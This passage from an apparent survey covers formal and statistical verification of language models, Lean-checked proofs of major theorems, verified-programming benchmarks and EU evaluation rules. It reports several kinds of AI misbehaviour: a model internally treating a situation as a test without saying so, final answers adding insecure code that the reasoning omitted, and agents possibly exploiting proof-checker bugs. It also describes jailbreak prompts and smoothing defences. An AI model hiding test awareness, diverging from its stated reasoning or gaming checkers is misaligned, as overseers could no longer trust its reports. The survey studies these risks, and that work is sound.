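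All these methods need detailed accounts of what networks do, but two leading groups have stopped making complete accounts their main goal. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully but now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

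Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that developers need tools for inspecting a model's internal activity now, even if those tools are imperfect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading what it writes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns another model's internal state into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training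 doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Descriptions like these can guide an investigation, but they can't replace the account of attention in the proofs by Gross and colleagues, because a description such as "the model suspects a test" doesn't define a calculation whose error someone could bound. For now, the most useful interpretability tools for large models therefore produce little that a proof could use.

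### What could revive this route

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, stand-ins may be unnecessary, along with proofs that they match the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises part of Goodfire's evidence: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished designs.

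Even if they do, the 2.9% is an average, and a proof would have to assume the worst case for the missing 92%. This is the problem of structureless error again. Reviving compact proofs for large models would therefore require both readable neurons and an efficient way to bound what the explanation leaves out.

Developers could instead build models that are easier to explain and check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* took this approach after attempts to find checkable circuits in existing models failed. It uses a solver to check whether a small circuit makes the same decision as a short reference program on every input in a stated set. The retrained autoencoder also supports this approach, because training for verification tightened its bound far more than a better verifier probably would have. Ladner and Althoff leave open whether developers can get tight enough bounds without making the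 model less capable.

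## Proven and statistical bounds on what a model will say

Bound propagation and compact proofs both try to cover many inputs at once. It is easier to take one prompt and work out how likely the model is to give an acceptable response. This doesn't require understanding how the network works, because anyone with the weights can run the model and read off the probability of every possible next token. It is still difficult because there are so many possible responses.

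### The probability of an acceptable response

Let μ(s) be the probability of a complete response s, and let Φ be the oracle. The probability of an acceptable response is

P = Σ μ(s), over all complete responses s that Φ accepts

Nobody can compute the whole sum, but a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each step. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) measured this on 153 prompts in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. For Google's Gemma models, the three most probable tokens together had over 90% of the probability on average.

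### How BEAVER computes its bounds

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this concentration to compute lower and upper bounds on P that are certain rather than statistical. Their program, which they first released in December 2025 and have since revised, grows a tree of partial responses. The tree starts from an empty response, and each branch adds one token. The program repeats two steps:

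1. It picks the most probable branch that is still open.
2. If the branch is a complete response, the oracle judges it. If not, one run of the model gives the probability of every next token, and the branch splits.

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that the oracle has accepted. The upper bound adds the probability of the open branches, because they might still lead to responses that the oracle accepts.

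Suppose a model has only three possible responses to "What is 34 plus 57?". They are "91" with probability 0.7, "It's 81" with probability 0.2 and "It's 91" with probability 0.1. Leaving out the end markers, the program would take these steps:

| Branch | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | Splits into "91" and "It's" | 0 | 1 |
| "91" | 0.7 | Oracle accepts it | 0.7 | 1 |
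| "It's" | 0.3 | Splits into "It's 81" and "It's 91" | 0.7 | 1 |
| "It's 81" | 0.2 | Oracle rejects it | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the model must answer correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, it has already failed, whether or not the last response is correct. Splitting a branch leaves both bounds unchanged, and each verdict can only narrow the gap between them, so the bounds are sound whenever the program stops.

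BEAVER normally stops when no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε. Expanding the most probable branch first reaches that point with the fewest runs of the model. A partial response is at least as probable as any continuation of it, so every method has to expand all the partial responses above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. Fewer than 1/ε partial responses of any one length can be above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, BEAVER needs at most 32,000 runs of the model.

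The gap between the bounds can be much larger than ε, because many small branches add up. For one model on a coding task, the gap averaged 0.25 with ε = 0.001. Reducing ε to 0.0001 narrowed the gap to 0.15 but took about five times as many runs.

### Results on five open models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy:** The model sees five names with email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron and has to supply the address for another name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
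- **Insecure code:** The model continues a C or C++ program from just before a known insecure line. A response fails if it matches a rule in a standard detector.
- **Toxicity:** The model continues a sentence. A response fails if a classifier called Detoxify scores any opening part of it at 0.5 or more.

They limited responses to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, all with adversarial instructions, such as a persona that does not have to follow the usual rules. They called a prompt risky if P was below 0.9 and safe if it was at least 0.9, so even a "safe" prompt can produce a violation up to one time in ten. They left a prompt unclassified if the bounds did not show which side of the threshold P was on.

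| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

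BEAVER was compared with a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses at random and counts the exact probability of each different one towards the bounds. Its bounds are also certain, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On toxicity with Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky, while the sampling verifier proved only 34 and needed over four times as many runs of the model.

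Much of this gap probably arises because, when later text cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can reject a whole branch of responses as soon as a toxic phrase appears, while the sampling verifier counts only the tiny probability of each full response. On privacy, where BEAVER judged only complete responses, the two methods found almost the same number of risky prompts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs.

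Ordinary statistics would also have done much better than the sampling verifier. On the average toxicity prompt, Llama-3.3-70B had at least a 76% chance of a toxic response. If someone draws ten responses and four are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval puts the failure rate above 12% with 95% confidence. Drawing ten responses takes at most 320 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average of 511. BEAVER adds certainty and a result that other people can recompute from the same weights. However, Wadhwa and colleagues report that the probabilities the server returned varied slightly between runs, so rounding affects these bounds too.

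Each prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy, with 32 prompts running at once. A full set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics card (two cards for the Llama model). For toxicity, the classifier took more of this time than the language model.

### Answers that depart from the reasoning

People often judge a reasoning model's safety by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. To test this practice, Wadhwa and colleagues took two reasoning models and sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task. They then used BEAVER to compute proven bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer after each sampled chain.

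On the coding task, many reasoning chains contained draft code that passed the security check. The answer was still risky, by the same 0.9 standard, after 22% of these chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 49% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On the toxicity task, when the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was risky only 5.8% of the time for the first model and 3.0% for the second.

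In the coding cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the reasoning stopped before the insecure line, which appeared only in the answer. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the problem, but these cases don't show that the models planned safe code and then wrote something else.

### Long responses and other settings

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so developers can use it on their own models, but outsiders can't use it through a service that returns only text. The published bounds apply at temperature 1, where the software draws tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. A lower temperature changes the distribution of responses, so a service that uses one needs new bounds.

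Long responses are a harder problem. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most probable 32-token response then has a probability of 3.4%, but by 66 tokens even the most probable partial response is below 0.001. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would stop there without having accepted any longer response. It could still prove a prompt risky if violations appeared early, but it could not prove the prompt safe. The experiments counted responses as complete when they reached the 32-token limit, so the bounds don't cover anything the model would have written after that.

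### Model checking on a truncated tree

Probabilistic model checking is an older technique for systems that move at random between a finite number of states. The user describes the system and writes a property in a formal logic, and a program computes the probability that the property holds. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb applied this to language models in a tool called LLMChecker, where each state is a piece of text and each step adds a token.

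To limit the number of states, the tool follows only the most probable tokens at each step. It stops adding tokens when their total probability reaches a threshold α or when it has k of them. The remaining probability goes to a dead-end state. The experiments covered between two and ten new tokens.

One test started from "The player won because" and measured the chance that the text would contain more male than female terms within five tokens. For Mistral-7B the chance was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for more female than male terms. In another test, which started from the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% chance of closely matching the original for the next five tokens, compared with 6% for Gemma-2B.

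These figures are exact only for the truncated tree. The gender test used α = 0.8, so each step could discard up to 20% of the probability, or more if it reached the limit of k = 15 tokens first. After five steps, the tree might cover only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability of the model's responses. The 3.65% is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure could be far higher. BEAVER avoids this problem by counting discarded probability in its upper bound.

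In the Mistral test, building a tree of about 255,000 states for just five tokens took more than six hours, and checking it took another seven. The logic can express properties that depend on the order of events, such as whether a text stays readable at every step, but this is of limited use with so few tokens.

### A proven lower bound on harm

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of responses, but only for harmful ones. They compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. The difference gives a direction that guides the search towards branches likely to become harmful. The total probability of the harmful branches it finds is a lower bound on the probability of harm. If the direction is misleading, the bound is lower but still sound.

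In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a prompt requesting software to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. With about 1,000 tokens of computation, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. The guided search proved that this probability was at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ when the model was restricted to its 20 most probable tokens at each step. If a hundred million people sent this exact prompt, at least four on average would receive a response that the oracle would call harmful. The model can therefore produce such a response, but the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 23 million to one in eleven.

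The method gives no upper bound on harm, so it can never prove a prompt safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. Their version proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. The test was unfavourable to the method because the threshold was a 10% chance of harm, and the method is designed for extremely rare harm.

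### Certificates over many prompts

Statistical certificates use sampling to bound a model's behaviour over a whole distribution of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) take prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and add the same random prefix to each. Each prefix is a sequence of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) or a jailbreak with slightly altered embeddings. A bias detector compares the responses. After many draws, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives bounds on the probability of unbiased responses.

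The same approach works for abilities. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) generates questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, and adds distracting text and synonyms. This adds a confidence interval to symbolic testing. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. One of its specifications covers driving decisions based on images. In right-turn scenarios in the rain, Qwen-VL gave wrong and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time.

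"Certificate" is a rather strong word for this kind of statistical bound. The theorem guarantees the interval's stated error rate for any model tested, but it proves nothing about the model itself. The formal description ensures that the draws are independent and lets others see exactly which prompts the figure covers, but those prompts may not resemble the ones users send.

BEAVER can replace part of the sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger set, so the number of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the whole set were risky, with 95% confidence. The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but its table gives a lower bound of 14% for Qwen3-4B on toxicity.

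### Randomised smoothing for text

A certificate over a distribution gives little assurance against a user who searches for the one prompt that breaks the model. Randomised smoothing can cover every small change to an input, including the worst one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces the method to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on image classification. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer is far enough ahead of the others, no small change to the image can alter the result.

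This kind of noise doesn't work on tokens because there are no values between them, so text versions hide or replace words instead. Suppose a filter receives a 20-word message, hides 16 words at random, classifies the message from the other four, and repeats this many times. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 20% of the copies, so the change can move the vote by at most 20 percentage points. A verdict of "harmful" with more than 70% of the vote therefore survives any change to one word. If the attacker changes two words, at least one is visible in 37% of the copies, so the verdict needs more than 87% of the vote. With three changed words, the figure rises to 51%, and even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the verdict will survive.

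The proof covers every possible replacement word, but the filter has to estimate the vote by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that this sampling takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. The guarantee also applies to the voting system, not the original model. Four words out of 20 are often too few to judge a message. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to strengthen guarantees against synonym swaps by keeping only the altered versions that preserve the meaning.

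SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, changes random characters in N copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. If each copy stops the attack with probability a, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

With ten copies and a = 0.8, this is 99.4%. But the calculation of a assumes that the attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. That assumption is plausible for the gibberish strings that automated attacks often produce. A persuasive request in plain English can still work after a few typing errors, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

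The methods differ in what they prove, what they sample and which cases they cover:

| Method | Proved | Sampled | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, one prompt | Lower and upper bounds on P | Nothing | All responses up to the length limit |
| LLMChecker | Exact probability in the truncated tree | Nothing | The more probable continuations of one text |
| Guided search for harm | Lower bound on the probability of harm | Only the examples that guide the search | Responses to one prompt |
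| Statistical certificates | Error rate of the interval | Prompts and responses | A stated distribution of prompts |
| BEAVER, many prompts | Bounds for each sampled prompt | Prompts | A stated distribution of prompts |
| Randomised smoothing | How far a change can move the vote | The vote | Every text within a set number of word changes |

### When the oracle is wrong

All these methods assume that the oracle's verdicts are correct. In the Wi-Fi experiment, the oracle counted a response as harmful if it named any of three packages. One of these is Scapy, a general networking tool, so the oracle counted a response that recommended Scapy but also warned that hacking is illegal. In the Enron test, five addresses from the same company may reveal a pattern such as first name, dot, surname. A model that follows the pattern can produce a real address without having memorised it, and the oracle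 would still record a leak. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles and have the same problem, but a bound with no sampling error can still be a poor measure of harm.

Testers can measure an oracle's error rate on examples with known answers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for language-model judges that screen inputs for attacks, using the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of attacks that a judge misses. It also corrects the bound for choosing the judge's prompt from several candidates. If a judge misses none of 300 labelled attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. If its prompt was chosen from 20 candidates using the same attacks, the bound rises to about 2%. Both figures assume that the labels are right and that future attacks resemble the 300.

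## Machine-checked proofs and programs as capability tests

Word lists, classifiers and language-model judges all accept some wrong answers. For proof tasks, a proof assistant can act as the oracle instead. Its kernel, a small program that the rest of the software can't overrule, checks the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that this checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An argument with a gap in it therefore fails, even if it is persuasive.

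### Two theorems in Lean

Most of the recent results use the proof assistant Lean. Here are two very short theorems in its language:

```
theorem small_sum : 34 + 57 = 91 := rfl
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

Each line has a name, a statement and, after `:=`, a proof. The proof `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides of the equation and check that they match. If a model wrote 81 instead of 91, Lean would reject the line, regardless of any explanation the model gave. The second theorem covers every pair of natural numbers, and its proof uses a theorem from Lean's library.

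The kernel accepts any valid proof, just as a puzzle simulator accepts any valid solution, so the tester doesn't need a stored solution. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance because it shows only that this proof fails. The statement may still be true, and the model may have a correct argument that it can't write formally.

The kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run each proof through several checkers by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof, based on set theory,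 that it never accepts a false proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether a statement is the one that somebody meant to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This line of Lean looks like the same claim:

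```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, however, the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject every attempted proof, which would eventually reveal the mistake.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. This program meets it:

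```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function discards its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so Lean accepts the proof. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

### The Riemann hypothesis

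On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after four checks:

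- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it the year before, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
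- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. They worked from an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he took another precaution, comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. This rules out an altered library that redefines terms to make the theorem easier to prove.

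*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no hidden assumptions. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

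These checks establish that the theorem is true without explaining why. Rubinstein's own guide to the argument, a 265-page draft, still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

### Two theorems with known proofs

Formalising a theorem means translating an existing proof into a language that a computer can check, which is a different task from proving a new theorem. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

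Buzzard, who has funding for a five-year project to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and confirmed that Claude's proof is correct. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the proof follows the early literature and that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from it. He values it as evidence of how quickly AI can now formalise thousands of pages. Claude's argument covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation by four mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes.

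In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The formal proof took 24 days and has 43.1 million lines.

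This project went beyond translation because some of the published arguments didn't work as written. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem forced them to use a different one.

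### How much people helped

| Result | Time | Human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Months | An expert in number theory guided Claude |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | One researcher directed dozens of agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 28.7 hours | No steering during the run, but people supplied milestones and proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents |

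Alpöge says that he steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards the right setting and that Claude outpaced him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Anthropic describes Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem as "largely autonomous". Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The team solved this by moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement splits into smaller ones and which of those are ready to work on. A researcher also gave direction.

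For the second run, Anthropic gave 1,000 agents general-purpose tools and a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents started with the statements of the theorem and 59 milestones, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas from the first formalisation. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the original. The second run is better evidence of unaided work than the first, but the agents were given the milestones, and choosing good ones is a large part of planning a long proof.

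Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors to their work on the finite simple groups, and they gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. Nobody has measured how much of the result would have been possible without these people.

### Benchmarks for verified programs

A benchmark sets many similar tasks and counts how many the model completes, whereas proving a famous theorem is a single success. For programs, *AlgoVeri* (2026) distinguishes the specification, the program and the proof that the program meets the specification. A model can be good at writing one of these and bad at another, so its score can depend on which ones the benchmark supplies.

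Two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether a model can turn an English description into a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, all in Lean. VERINA has 189 tasks, and CLEVER has 161, adapted from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. To pass a CLEVER task, a model must also prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference specification.

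*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that automated tests flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries as defective, 16 of them because they constrained the output too little. This is a serious problem because CLEVER requires a model to prove its specification equivalent to the benchmark's. A model that wrote the correct, stricter specification could not prove it equivalent to a weak one, so it would fail the task.

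Most other benchmarks supply the specification. The table shows results from two of them:

| Test | Specification | Program | Proof | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 423 Lean tasks | Given | Model writes | Model writes | GPT-5.4: 95.0% |
| VeriContest, programs | Not required | Model writes | Not required | GPT-5.5: 92.18% |
| VeriContest, proofs | Given | Given | Model writes | GPT-5.5: 13.95% |

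The first score comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026). Its tasks came from a larger benchmark and included VERINA's 189. The agent could search Mathlib and call the model up to 50 times per task. The other two scores come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). VeriContest has 946 problems from programming-contest websites, and its programs are in Rust.

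The 95.0% and 13.95% results come from different tasks and tools, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was far worse at proofs than GPT-5.4. Yao's agent wrote its own programs, so it could choose ones that were easy to prove correct, while VeriContest's proof task fixes the program in advance. VeriContest also uses Verus, which passes the logic to an automatic solver. Donaldson explains that when such a solver fails, the user gets little idea what to change, and that renaming a variable can break a proof that used to work. The VeriContest paper presents a Rust verifier backed by Lean as a way to solve the benchmark, so 13.95% is a baseline and probably not the current limit.

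Most of these tests are short, self-contained exercises. *AutoSpec* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks don't systematically cover real software, so it mechanically translates Rust programs into Lean. *P³* (2026) uses libraries from GitHub and requires the model to write both the program and the proof.

*Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories and counts only complete solutions. Scoring the share of specifications proved would be misleading, because an agent could raise its score by proving the easy ones. A specification may also be unproved because the program is wrong.

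### Specifications written by models

The kernel rejects a model's program or proof if it is wrong, but it can accept a program and proof built on a wrong specification. The specification is therefore the part of verified programming where errors are most likely to go undetected, even if models write specifications no worse than they write proofs.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested this step on the 164 HumanEval problems. They gave six models a description and a correct program for each problem and asked for a specification in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

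One problem is to sort only the elements at positions divisible by three, counting from zero. For the input [5, 1, 2, 3], the right output is [3, 1, 2, 5]. The specification that Yang and colleagues give as an example has three conditions:

1. The output is a rearrangement of the input.
2. Elements at the other positions stay where they were.
3. Elements at positions divisible by three are in ascending order.

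Without the first condition, [0, 1, 2, 0] would also be acceptable.

Yang and colleagues test a specification by substituting specific inputs and outputs into it. The specification should accept the right outputs, an average of 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong ones. They generate the wrong outputs by mutation testing, making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing one operator with another, and keeping outputs that differ from the right ones. A language model tries to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each right output. If it can prove that the specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is too weak.

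Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, 1.22%. These scores are much lower than those for programs. Yang and colleagues also ran the tests for right outputs on 164 specifications that experts had written and reviewed. Gemini again did best of the six models, but it completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164, or 30.49%. A model that wrote specifications as good as the experts' would therefore score about 30%, unless its versions were easier to check, so Gemini's score doesn't mean that 72% of its specifications were wrong.

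The study is better evidence of how the models differ than of how often any of them is wrong. Its six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both writing and checking.

The tests for wrong outputs can also miss a weak specification. The weak sorting specification correctly rejects a list in descending order, so the tests need a list in ascending order with the wrong elements to expose it. When the language model judges that a specification rejects a wrong output, it doesn't have to prove this, so a mistaken judgement can let a weak specification pass.

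### What one checked proof shows about ability

A checked proof establishes that the formal statement is true and that the system produced a proof of it at least once. This is about as strong as behavioural evidence gets that a system is able to do something. Luck can't plausibly produce thousands of correct steps, and the kernel leaves almost no room for grading errors. Contamination could have helped with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof was published in 1995, but it can't explain the Riemann proof, because there was no earlier proof to memorise.

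"The system" here includes the people, the tools and the computing budget. The kernel's result would be the same whether Alpöge or Claude had supplied the main idea, so evidence of how much people contributed has to come from records of the work or from runs without human help.

The result doesn't give a success rate. People hear about these three theorems because the attempts succeeded, and any number of attempts at similarly difficult problems could have failed. Success at proofs also doesn't automatically carry over to work that has no formal statement, such as the AI evaluations that METR's staff judged useless.

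### Safeguards

Someone who knows the subject should read the formal statement and every definition it uses before anyone relies on a checked result. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easy because the definitions were already in Mathlib. Buzzard estimates that the statement about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

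He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense for some mistakes, such as a definition that accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof should have failed. But a definition that accidentally let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't protect against that mistake.

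Readers should also check that the formal theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

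For programs, testers can try a specification on examples before attempting a proof. They should include wrong outputs as well as right ones, because only wrong outputs can reveal that a specification is too weak. It also helps to write some wrong outputs by hand, such as the empty list for a sorting function, instead of getting them all from mutated programs.

Developers who present a proof as evidence of ability should report every attempt, including failures, along with what people contributed and how much computation each attempt used. Martin's account partly does this. It mentions the failed early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem and reports that more than half of the later runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because a shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. To estimate a success rate, developers would also have to choose the theorems in advance and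 publish the result for each one.

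## Tests and proofs in safety claims about deployed AI systems

Regulators and AI companies rely almost entirely on behavioural testing when they decide whether a language model is safe enough to release. Proof plays a small role in one series of standards and a few products, and some researchers want safety claims to rely on it much more. Their critics doubt that proof can support such claims, at least about the dangers that matter most.

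### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Companies may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

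Under the chapter, evaluation continues throughout a model's life. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 applies this standard to elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must minimise weak elicitation and deception by the model, and their methods must match what potential misusers could do. Evaluators might give the model more computation, better tools or extra training.

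Some company reports that the institute reviewed give pass@5 results, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@5 of 67%. For a dangerous ability, pass@5 is usually the relevant figure, because an attacker can try again.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators. Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a flawed benchmark could help a model avoid outside evaluation.

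None of these duties requires a formal proof. The state-of-the-art clause might cover proofs if they became the best way to assess some risk, but no verifier can yet handle a whole frontier model.

### Release decisions and safety cases

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, with little human direction.

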